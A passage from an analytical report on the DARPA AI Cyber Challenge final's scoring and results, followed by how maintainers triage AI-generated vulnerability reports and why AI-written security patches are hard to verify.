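Zhang, Park and colleagues explain that these weights reflect how much developer time each output saves. A patch saves more time than a PoV because it fixes the problem rather than only proving that it exists.

The organisers also rewarded speed. They multiplied the value of each PoV, patch and verdict by

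0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time),

which falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. For a verdict, the clock started when the organisers sent out the scanner report.

A bundle links outputs that concern the same vulnerability. Correctly pairing a PoV with a patch adds half their combined value, and linking the matching scanner report to both adds 3 more points. If any link is wrong, the bundle's value is subtracted from the team's score. Zhang, Park and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but in DARPA's formula a wrong link also sets the points for the scanner report to 0, which would limit the loss to 4. One team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (Fuzzing Brain), scored a total of −1.1 points for its Java bundles.

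The accuracy multiplier is

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r is the share of a team's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

Suppose a system submits a PoV and a matching patch halfway through the available time. The time factor is 0.75, so the PoV earns 1.5 points and the patch 4.5. Correctly bundling the two adds 3 points, half their combined score, for a total of 9. If the system also made three inaccurate submissions, r is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9375 and the score drops to 8.44. The table shows the same case with other numbers of inaccurate submissions.

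| Inaccurate submissions | r | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.974 | 8.77 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.938 | 8.44 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 6.15 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 3.10 |

A few wrong guesses therefore lower the score only slightly. Two useless patches take 0.23 points from the system in this example, while a guess that works earns at least 3 points before the multiplier. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a competitor's account based on interviews with all the teams, describes how Theori planned its submissions around this scoring. Its system would submit up to two speculative patches for each patch backed by a PoV.

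On some challenges, Theori's system submitted bursts of invalid patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues suspect that it generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Only 31.7% of its counted patches were accurate, and the multiplier reduced its score by 16.3 points. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million. Without that loss, it would have finished second and won $3 million.

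### How the organisers judged each output

To submit a PoV, a system sent the bytes of the input and named the harness and sanitizer to use. The organisers then replayed the input, 100 times by default. These repeated runs exposed a systemd bug that some teams had missed because they ran the input only once. Any crash the organisers could reproduce in the software counted, even without a sanitizer report. A crash that came only from the harness earned nothing, but neither it nor a second PoV for the same bug lowered the team's accuracy.

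Patches went through more checks. The organisers applied each patch to the original code, built the software and ran its functional tests. They also grouped the PoVs from all the teams, along with their own, by underlying vulnerability, and a patch had to stop every PoV in its group. In an example from DARPA's guide, three teams and the organisers have five PoVs between them for one vulnerability, so a patch that stops only four scores no points.

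This rule was new in the final. In the 2024 semifinal, a team needed its own PoV before its patch could score, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching than at finding bugs. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) adds that using everyone's PoVs forces teams to fix the cause of a bug instead of just filtering out one crashing input. The rule also gave teams a reason to attack each other's work, and Trail of Bits planned to submit PoVs that might break its rivals' patches.

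DARPA banned changes to the harness or the tests. It also banned unrealistic fixes, such as fixing a double free by removing every call that frees memory. A patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to build, fixed nothing or duplicated another patch. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not count as inaccurate, because developers routinely revise patches after seeing test results. Some patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong.

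A scanner report named a place in the code and a type of flaw, but included no input to run. The system had to judge the report "correct" or "incorrect" and write a justification. The organisers compared the verdict with their own but did not score the justification, so a system could earn the point with bad reasoning. Only the last verdict on each report could score, and any earlier ones counted as inaccurate.

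### What the scores measured

Zhang, Park and colleagues analysed the competition's official records and produced the fullest account of the results. The group includes members of three competing teams (Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the competition. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, which won the competition, directed the work. The points come from the official database, so the researchers' interests are more likely to affect the explanations than the numbers.

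The table shows each team's points after the accuracy multiplier.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Verdicts | Bundles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
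| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

The ranking is a poor guide to how well each system could find bugs. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for PoVs but came sixth, mainly because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission software. Trail of Bits and Theori did well early on and then stopped scoring, probably because of a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. After Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, its only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single bug. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

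Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct. The systems usually wrote a patch in response to a particular PoV, so they already had the pairing. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles had a patch that did not work, and the other linked items that did not match.

### Planted bugs and ordinary fuzzing

In August 2025, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven systems had together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA first said it had planted 70, then corrected the number to 63. The systems therefore found 86% and patched 68%, compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal, which used different challenges.

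To see how much of this needed AI, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same bugs three times, with 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours in each run. Across the three runs, it found 34 of the 63 bugs (30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java). Java inputs often have to follow stricter formats, and many of the Java bugs made a program run too long or use too much memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

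The fuzzer had an advantage over the competing systems, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that could reach a planted bug. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C bugs easy to find. Their notes show that they intended the challenges in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

The AI systems found 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in challenges that supplied a set of code changes. A language model can read the changed lines, work out what might be wrong with them and write an input that reaches them, whereas an ordinary fuzzer doesn't use the changes. Two teams had fuzzers that aim at chosen code, but in the changed code these fuzzers found no bugs that the other teams missed.

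Other bugs needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form or a spreadsheet that makes the program contact another server. In some cases, the program first transformed or checked the input, for example by decompressing data, decoding a web address or comparing text with a pattern. Randomly changed files rarely pass such a step, but a model can read its code and construct data that does.

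The comparison does not show how much the language models contributed, because the teams also used better starting inputs and modified fuzzers, and nobody reran the systems with the models switched off. There is indirect evidence for the models from three teams that relied mostly on basic fuzzing plus language models. All three found several bugs that the researchers' fuzzer had missed. A longer fuzzing run, or a different fuzzer, might also have found some of the 22.

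Neither the fuzzer nor the AI systems found seven of the planted bugs. Two were in curl, where an input had to pass through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling to reach them, and the models' small errors added up. The other five were in a harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. A bug near the start of the program's run kept causing timeouts, which stopped the fuzzers from reaching the later bugs.

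If DARPA's total of 54 is right, the AI systems also missed two bugs that ordinary fuzzing found. Individual systems missed many more, often for mundane reasons. For example, only Trail of Bits caught an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, because detecting the bug requires UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer and the other teams either left that tool out or used it incorrectly.

### Bugs that nobody planted

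The systems also found bugs that were already in the projects. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 bugs across ten projects, with ten bugs in C and 15 in Java. The systems had patched 12 of them, and every team had found at least one.

Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its count while the organisers were still reporting the bugs to maintainers, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* marks the figures as awaiting further information. The later study could draw on the complete database. Further analysis may have revealed more bugs, or the researchers may have counted separately some crashes that DARPA had treated as one. Organisers can match crashes to the bugs they planted, but the total for other bugs depends on someone's decision about which crashes share a cause.

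These bugs were real in that they caused crashes or sanitizer reports in code the organisers had not altered, but they were not necessarily all serious. Of the ten in C, two were buffer overflows, four were integer overflows and one was a memory leak. Several of the Java bugs made the program run out of memory.

### The 13 scanner reports

The organisers sent out 13 scanner reports during the final, of which eight described a real flaw and five did not. The table shows how each system reached its verdicts and how many it got right.

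| Team | Main basis for a verdict | Reports answered | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | A PoV that matches the report | 8 | 6 |
| Trail of Bits | A PoV that matches the report | 1 | 1 |
| Fuzzing Brain | A matching PoV, otherwise a model's judgement | 7 | 7 |
| Theori | A match in its own list of suspected bugs | 7 | 5 |
| Shellphish | A model's judgement | 12 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A model's judgement, or a PoV if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 |
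| Lacrosse | A model's judgement | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Park and colleagues report Fuzzing Brain's accuracy as 100% in one place and 87.5% in another. The lower figure probably includes a verdict that the system later replaced. Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped scoring before the last six reports went out, which partly explains why they answered so few.

Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain answered only "correct". If one of their PoVs crashed the program at the place a report described, that was good evidence that the report was true. Without such a PoV, the report might be false, or the team might not have found the right input yet. Replays could not settle which, because a report is false only if no input triggers the flaw. Fuzzing Brain left six reports unanswered, the five false ones and one true one, and its verdicts alone could not distinguish the true one from the rest.

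Having a PoV did not guarantee a correct verdict on a report. Team Atlanta wrongly matched PoVs to two of the false reports. All of its counted PoVs reproduced in the organisers' replays, so the crashes themselves were real.

A model that reads the code can label a report "incorrect", and 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish used this method to judge all or nearly all of the reports. Each got three wrong. Labelling every report "correct" would have got eight of the 13 right, so their results are less impressive than they look. The competition also had only five false reports, too few to show how well models can recognise them.

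These two teams nevertheless earned the most points for verdicts, because a wrong verdict only slightly lowered the accuracy multiplier, while submitting no verdict earned nothing. A maintainer might weigh wrong and missing verdicts differently, since wrongly dismissing a true report leaves a vulnerability in the software.

The organisers could mark these answers because they had prepared the reports and knew which ones were meant to be false. A maintainer who receives a scanner report doesn't know in advance whether it is correct. If a system calls the report correct and supplies a PoV, the maintainer can rerun it, but if the system calls the report incorrect, the maintainer has to check its reasoning, which the competition did not score.

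### The released systems

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the winner. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used the technology in critical infrastructure software.

Few people outside the teams could run the released code. Trail of Bits warned in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that its system, Buttercup, was built for the competition's infrastructure and was not very user-friendly. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on a cloud setup that no longer exists. They built a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary local machine and moved Team Atlanta's system to it, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, in eight OSS-Fuzz projects.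 Most of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, Team Atlanta's home university, so their success does not show how easily outsiders could do the same with another team's code.

Cost may be another obstacle. DARPA put the average at about $152 per successful PoV, patch, verdict or bundle. However, its slides give total spending of $359,000, and the accuracy figures from Zhang, Park and colleagues imply about 430 successes that counted towards the score, which is more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one bug.

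## Why triage cannot be settled by rerunning the finding

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge decided beforehand which crashes counted as vulnerabilities and how many points each was worth. Maintainers have to decide for themselves whether a reproduced crash is a vulnerability and how much it matters. Those decisions depend on facts outside the program, such as how people use it and what the project has promised them.

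In May 2026, the curl project received a report on its code from Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which the model had confirmed only by rereading the source code. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's security team spent hours on them and accepted one, which it rated low severity.

A larger batch arrived in November from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Curl had asked to join. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, with reports and files for reproducing the problems. The table shows how curl's maintainers assessed both batches.

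| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos report, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

The reversed finding described correct code as a flaw and proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports in the second batch identified a real problem, so the scanner was mostly right that the code had problems but wrong about how much they mattered for security.

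Curl had also just raised its standard for vulnerabilities, and now classes more of the very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. The same input causing the same crash could therefore count as a Low-severity vulnerability in the spring and an ordinary bug in November.

### Whether an attacker can reach the code

Rerunning a finding shows that an input can reach the bug from the test harness, but an attacker has to reach it through an application that someone uses. Stenberg complains that AI models now find sequences of calls or combinations of options that make curl misbehave but that no real application is likely to contain. In other cases, the failure happens every time, so a developer who wrote such code would notice it immediately.

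Sometimes the conditions for an attack are merely rare. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find CVE-2026-92392, which Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. It is a use-after-free that a malicious server can trigger while curl uploads data to it over HTTP/2. The report included a container image for reproducing the bug, and curl's team confirmed it within hours.

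But to run code on the victim's machine, the server needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes and must know the victim's processor type. The victim's program must also reserve blocks of memory in a particular order, which varies with the Linux distribution, the C library and the application. A container fixes all these conditions in the attacker's favour. Curl's team considered them very hard to meet elsewhere and rated the bug High instead of Critical.

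A more realistic rerun can settle part of triage. The DeepBinary benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tests how well AI agents find bugs in the Windows kernel without its source code. It runs each PoC as an ordinary user on a fresh copy of Windows with default settings, so a crash shows that an ordinary user of a standard installation can reach the bug.

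A library such as curl has no standard installation of this kind, because the applications that use it determine which functions are called and with what data. Most people who build curl into their products never tell the project, so its maintainers have to estimate how it is used.

### Whether the behaviour breaks a promise

A project's threat model states which attackers the project defends against and what it leaves to users and other software. Three of Mythos's five findings did not count as vulnerabilities under curl's threat model, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already states. If the documentation says applications must not do something and a PoC does it, the mistake is in the PoC. A project could abuse this rule by documenting a dangerous flaw instead of fixing it, so outsiders may reasonably object to the threat model itself.

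Projects also differ on which failures count as vulnerabilities. In the AI Cyber Challenge, an input that made a program run for too long could count. DeepBinary excludes hangs and exhausted memory but accepts any crash caused by dereferencing a null pointer.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines how maintainers handled 120,918 bug reports, not just security reports, from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting reports included intended behavior, misuse by the reporter, and problems outside the project's scope. Any of these reasons can still apply when a finding is successfully reproduced.

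An AI system had discovered the bug in 396 of the reports. Maintainers had given no clear verdict on 62% of these by late October 2026. Liu and colleagues think this is because such reports often concern subtle or theoretical flaws. Many of the reports are also recent, so some verdicts may still be pending.

### Whether the bug is already known

Recipients usually group crashes by a signature made from the type of error and the top of the stack trace. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for AI bug-finding, uses up to three function names and leaves out any that belong to the sanitizer, the harness or system libraries. Suppose a function called `read_name` copies text without checking its length. A crash might then have this signature:

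`heap-buffer-overflow|read_name|parse_header|parse_file`

If `parse_footer` also calls `read_name`, the same mistake produces a second signature. The maintainer receives two reports for a bug that one added check would fix.

Mistaking two bugs for one is the more dangerous error. If `read_name` copies text in two places and neither has a check, both crashes can get the same signature. A maintainer who fixes one bug and closes both reports leaves the other vulnerability in the software.

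In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers counted five separate buffer overflows in shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. All five were in one large function, `json_parse_ex`, and differed only in their line numbers. Zhang, Park and colleagues report that grouping by function or by general similarity treated them as one bug.

Adding line numbers to the signature would separate these five, but it would also split other bugs, because memory corruption from a single mistake can cause crashes in several places. Kim and colleagues compared the stack traces within each of ten known Windows bugs, using 48 reports. Grouping by trace alone would have counted the ten bugs as 20. *GPTrace* (2025) uses a language model to compare the text of stack traces and sanitizer reports, and it groups crashes more accurately than older methods, but it still cannot use a difference that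 appears in neither text.

Kim and colleagues treat two reports as duplicates if one minimal fix would repair both. This definition is closer to what a maintainer needs, but someone has to decide what the minimal fix is. In shadowsocks, the same mistake appeared in five places, and some teams' systems detected the repetition and produced a patch that repaired all five. That patch could count as five fixes or as a single fix for a single bug.

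Good grouping matters more as inputs become easier to produce. A maintainer who spent five minutes on each of the more than 1,200 PoVs that Lacrosse's system produced for one bug would need over 100 hours.

A bug may also be known to people other than the recipient. It is worth running the input on the newest version just before sending a report, because this can show whether someone has already fixed the bug. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public ledger of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's bug-finding programme, and counted 18 findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

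If another researcher has reported the bug privately and nobody has fixed it yet, the newest version still crashes, so rerunning the input doesn't reveal the duplicate. Only the maintainers and the other researcher know about that report. Public records are incomplete for fixed bugs too. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, cites research on security fixes that developers made without an advisory or a CVE number. If an AI system presents one of these old bugs as new, there may be no public record to contradict it.

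### How severe the bug is

Most of the industry rates severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on an assessor's answers to eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complicated it is, what access it requires, and whether a victim has to do something. Three concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems. The last, called scope, is whether the attack affects anything outside the security authority of the vulnerable component.

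Each answer has a fixed number. In version 3.1, if the scope does not change and there is some harm, the score is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,

with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the three kinds of harm, and AV, AC, PR and UI for the attacker's position (the "attack vector"), complexity, required access and user interaction. A different formula applies if the scope changes.

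For a flaw that runs an attacker's code when the victim opens a document, all three kinds of harm are high (0.56 each), which makes the first part 5.87. The attack is simple (0.77) and needs no prior access (0.85), but the victim has to act (0.62). If the assessor considers it a network attack (0.85), the second part is 2.84 and the score is 8.8. If the assessor considers it local (0.55), because the program reads a file on the victim's own computer, the second part is 1.83 and the score is 7.8. The table also gives the scores for a changed scope.

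| Attacker's position | Scope | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Unchanged | 7.8 | High |
| Network | Unchanged | 8.8 | High |
| Local | Changed | 8.6 | High |
| Network | Changed | 9.6 | Critical |

The CVSS formula is exact, but people disagree about the inputs. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate published vulnerabilities. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% rated the attack as network and 30% as local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, which a victim triggers by opening a PDF, about 60% chose local and 40% network. The majority's answer matches the official guidance in both cases.

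Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed a severity level. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had already described as difficult, so assessors probably agree more often on other vulnerabilities, though the types they studied are among the most common.

CVSS also leaves out much of what a particular user needs to know. Its base score is meant to be the same for everyone, whether the software runs in a hospital or on an unused test machine. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity and not risk. The curl team doesn't publish CVSS scores. It uses four severity levels instead, and often compares a new flaw with earlier ones.

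The person who finds a bug and the software's maintainer may also have different incentives. A bug bounty usually pays more for a severe flaw, while a severe rating gives the maintainer urgent work and bad publicity. Stenberg writes that researchers practically never understate a problem they report to curl.

AI models seem to overstate severity too. Among findings in the ledger that both Anthropic's Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic may have reported its most serious findings first, which could explain Claude's high figure but not the difference, since both rated the same bugs. The ledger does not include the answers behind Claude's ratings, so outsiders cannot tell which questions caused the disagreement. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for ranking vulnerabilities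 and benefits if customers doubt other ratings.

In the November batch for curl, Anthropic's analysis rated 44 of the 45 findings Low and the other Medium. These ratings were far more modest, but 40 of the findings still did not meet curl's definition of a vulnerability.

### Whether the bug is worth fixing

In 2025, Google's Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg, video-processing software that Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use. The bug was in the decoder for Smush, a video format from the game company LucasArts. FFmpeg's developers wrote that the problem concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. They fixed it but called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*.

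The developers objected mainly to the work of fixing the bugs. Volunteers maintain nearly all of FFmpeg, and they questioned whether Google, one of the world's richest companies, should search their code with AI without also supplying fixes. According to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*, they wanted Google to fund the project or stop sending it bugs. They also objected to Google's deadlines. Under a policy from July 2025, Google announces within a week that it has reported a vulnerability, and publishes the details after 90 days whether or not a patch exists.

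Google also has a good case. FFmpeg chooses a decoder based on the file it receives, so an attacker could send a Smush file to a website that accepts video uploads, even if none of its users has ever played the game. Someone else could find the same bug and keep it secret. If the website's operators know about the problem, they can switch off the decoder before a patch arrives. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* gives the bug's rating as medium impact, and the game's age does not prove that rating wrong.

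Both sides accepted that the bug was real, so rerunning the file would not have settled the dispute. They disagreed about who should fix the bug and how quickly. FFmpeg could have removed the decoder, but the project aims to play every video file ever made. A project with a different aim might well have deleted the code.

Maintainers are not entirely free to ignore minor vulnerabilities. The curl project considered dismissing everything rated Low, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, and someone else could assign a CVE number if the project refused. Since 26 October 2026, the project has instead handled Low and Medium vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. The project still keeps High and Critical vulnerabilities private.

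### How well AI systems do triage

If AI can write the reports, perhaps it could sort them too. According to figures from a conference talk, relayed in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), Microsoft now receives about 10,000 vulnerability reports a month, and 24% of them contain nothing to fix. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that for each one, which comes to at least 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time engineers.

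AI systems already do routine sorting well. *TianoForge* (2026) describes a system for TianoCore, a project that develops firmware for starting computers. The system chose the right person for a report in 97.3% of cases. On a set of 37 reports, triage took the system an average of seven minutes, compared with almost 11 days for people, although much of the 11 days was presumably spent waiting. The set contained only two pairs of duplicates, too few to test duplicate detection properly.

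DeepBinary provides the best evidence on harder questions. It reruns each PoC on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, which settles whether the crash is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then compares the finder's explanation with the records of the crashes and decides whether the explanation is right, whether the bug is a duplicate and what an attacker could gain. Kim and colleagues tested this judge on cases with known answers:

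- It rejected all 30 reports in which the researchers had paired a real crash with a false explanation.
- It sorted the 48 reports of ten known bugs into the right ten groups.
- It agreed with the software companies about the type of impact in 95% of its answers on 30 published vulnerabilities.

In the main experiments, people corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts and 54 of another 892. Nearly all the corrections concerned duplicates or impact.

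These results are strong, but the researchers had already answered the questions that maintainers argue about. They defined the attacker as an ordinary user of Windows with default settings and took the types of impact from Microsoft's bounty programme, and the model then applied these rules. Deliberately false explanations may also be easier to spot than an agent's mistakes. The judge was the same model as the best-performing finder, so it may have made some of the same errors.

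Unlike a replay, this judge has to read the finder's explanation of the bug, so both the judge and the explanation become part of the trusted base. Kim and colleagues limit the risk by withholding the PoC's source code and the agent's working notes, and by requiring the explanation to fit crashes the system itself has observed.

AI systems have done much worse at rating severity from a report alone. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight language models 240 reports from the bug bounty website Huntr for which the finder and the software's developers had agreed on a CVSS rating. With ordinary prompting, the best model chose the right level for 49.6% of the reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.2%. Extra training raised one small model to 56.3%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the model's settings using the same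 240 reports.

Most of the mistakes were overestimates. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. The models often treated harm that a report called possible as harm that had happened, and assumed the worst case where a report left gaps. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires that no worse attack exists. A report rarely contains evidence of that.

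The eight models are old; the newest is DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, on four reports. It made no arithmetic mistakes, but in one case it inferred that an attacker could take over an account, which the reporter had not claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. The published scores for that flaw were 3.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database and 8.1 on Huntr. The two sources' scores differed on three of the four reports, so it is unclear what the correct scores were.

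For the three reports about libraries, Opus 5.5 marked the attacker's position as undetermined when the prompt allowed it. This answer is more useful than a guess because a maintainer who knows how applications use the library can supply the missing fact.

People therefore still have to write the threat model, supply facts about how the software is used, and check cases near an important boundary. At curl, for example, the choice between Medium and High severity determines whether a report becomes public before a fix exists. If an AI system rated a serious flaw too low and nobody checked, the project would publish the flaw before fixing it.

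People also need to check some of the reports that an AI system rejects. Ellis notes that wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour, while wrongly rejecting one leaves the bug in place. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of AI agents that filter warnings from code scanners, also mentions the risk that an agent correctly rejects the reported problem when the same code contains a different vulnerability.

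Suppose a system rejects 2,400 reports a month, and a person checks 100 of the rejections at random and finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, up to 3% of the rejections could still be wrong, so the system could be rejecting up to about 70 real vulnerabilities a month.

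## Why a patch is harder to check than the bug it fixes

Once maintainers accept a finding, they need a patch, and AI systems often send one along with the report. A crashing input only has to make the program fail once, but a patch has to be right for every input. Let F(x) mean that input x triggers the flaw in the old program, and F′(x) that it still does so in the patched program. An ideal patch meets two conditions:

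1. For every x, F′(x) is false.
2. For every x where F(x) is false, the patched program does exactly what the old one did.

The first condition means the flaw is gone, and the second means the patch hasn't broken anything users rely on. The second is stricter than most maintainers need, because nobody relies on everything a program does. But anyone who relaxes it has to decide which behaviour a patch must preserve.

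### A parser fixed on one path

Suppose a program reads a name from a file into a 16-byte buffer. The file's first byte gives its format. In format 1 the next byte gives the length of the name, and in format 2 the next two bytes do.

```
if byte 1 is 1:
    n = byte 2
    copy n bytes into the buffer
if byte 1 is 2:
    n = 256 × byte 2 + byte 3
    copy n bytes into the buffer
```

Neither branch checks that the name fits. The PoC is a format 1 file with a 20-letter name, which writes four bytes past the end of the buffer. The table shows how three possible patches behave.

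| Patch | PoC | Format 2, 20 letters | Either format, 16 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reject n > 16 in format 1 | rejected | overflow | loads |
| B: reject n > 15 in both formats | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| C: reject n > 16 in both formats | rejected | rejected | loads |

Only patch C meets both conditions. Patch A leaves the second path open, and patch B rejects 16-letter names that used to load, but replaying the PoC gives the same result for all three.

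The PoC tests one file, but there are 2^8000 possible files of 1,000 bytes alone. With patch A, about one in 256 1,000-byte files still triggers the flaw, because nearly every file that starts with a 2 declares a length above 16. Random testing would find such a file almost at once. Real programs, though, may reach the second path only after a checksum or decompression step that random files rarely pass.

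### What the usual checks miss

The usual checks on a patch are that the program still compiles, that the PoC no longer triggers the flaw, and that the project's own tests pass.

Compiling a patch catches mistakes such as a misspelled function name, but it does not test what the program does. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) asked a Gemini Flash model for 319 patches to 64 Java vulnerabilities, each written in a single attempt without running anything. The study found that 86.8% of the patches compiled, but only 24.8% passed both the security tests and the functional tests. Of the patches for input validation flaws, 95% compiled but none fixed the flaw.

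The PoC check misses other inputs that reach the flaw, as with patch A, and damage to normal behaviour, as with patch B.

A project's tests can catch that damage, but developers usually wrote them before anyone knew of the flaw, so the tests rarely try inputs close to the ones that trigger it. They also mostly check that the program handles ordinary input correctly, which a vulnerable program usually does. In Al-Maamari's study, the PoC check exposed 33 patches (10.3%) that passed all the functional tests but left the flaw exploitable.

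Even together, the three checks miss a lot. For *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. The developers who originally fixed these bugs also added tests for the behaviour they wanted. Le and colleagues hid those tests from the AI agent and ran them on its patches.

| Model | Patch stops the PoC | Patch passes the older tests | Patch passes the developers' new tests |
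|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the proof of concept failed the new tests. The older tests barely distinguished the models, since nearly every patch passed them.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. If one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an array, PHP could incorrectly treat both as strings and crash. The developers corrected the check that decides which endpoints are strings. A defensive patch could instead raise an error whenever either endpoint turns out not to be a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But the defensive patch rejects mixtures that PHP is supposed to accept, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, a call included in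 the developers' new test.

A sound patch can fail the developers' tests if a test depends on a design choice that the patch makes differently. Reading the patches avoids this problem. *CodeMechanic* (2026), which presents a patching tool, examined 51 of the tool's patches that had passed a PoC replay and judged 34 acceptable, 17 of which did the same thing as the developers' own repair. The 17 it rejected broke something the program was meant to do.

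### What reviewers rejected in the AI Cyber Challenge study

Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the 63 planted vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge to two baseline agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a working PoV with its sanitizer report. Two reviewers then read the patches that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests.

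The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 results from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). These figures seem to count vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, because each agent ran three times and Claude Code's 20 rejections and 33 correctly patched vulnerabilities add up to 53. Model fees for both agents totaled $341, while the review took two person-weeks, which would cost far more at any ordinary salary.

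Zhang, Park and colleagues sorted the errors into five kinds.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong cause | In PDFBox, agents stopped infinite loops by limiting the number of repetitions, without repairing the logic that made them endless. |
| Incomplete fix | In systemd and libexif, agents dealt with a leftover pointer in the code that called a faulty memory function, but did not repair the function. |
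| Changed behaviour | In libavif, an image library, a patch gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. |
| New bug | In shadowsocks, an extra `break` statement meant that part of the encoding code could never run. |
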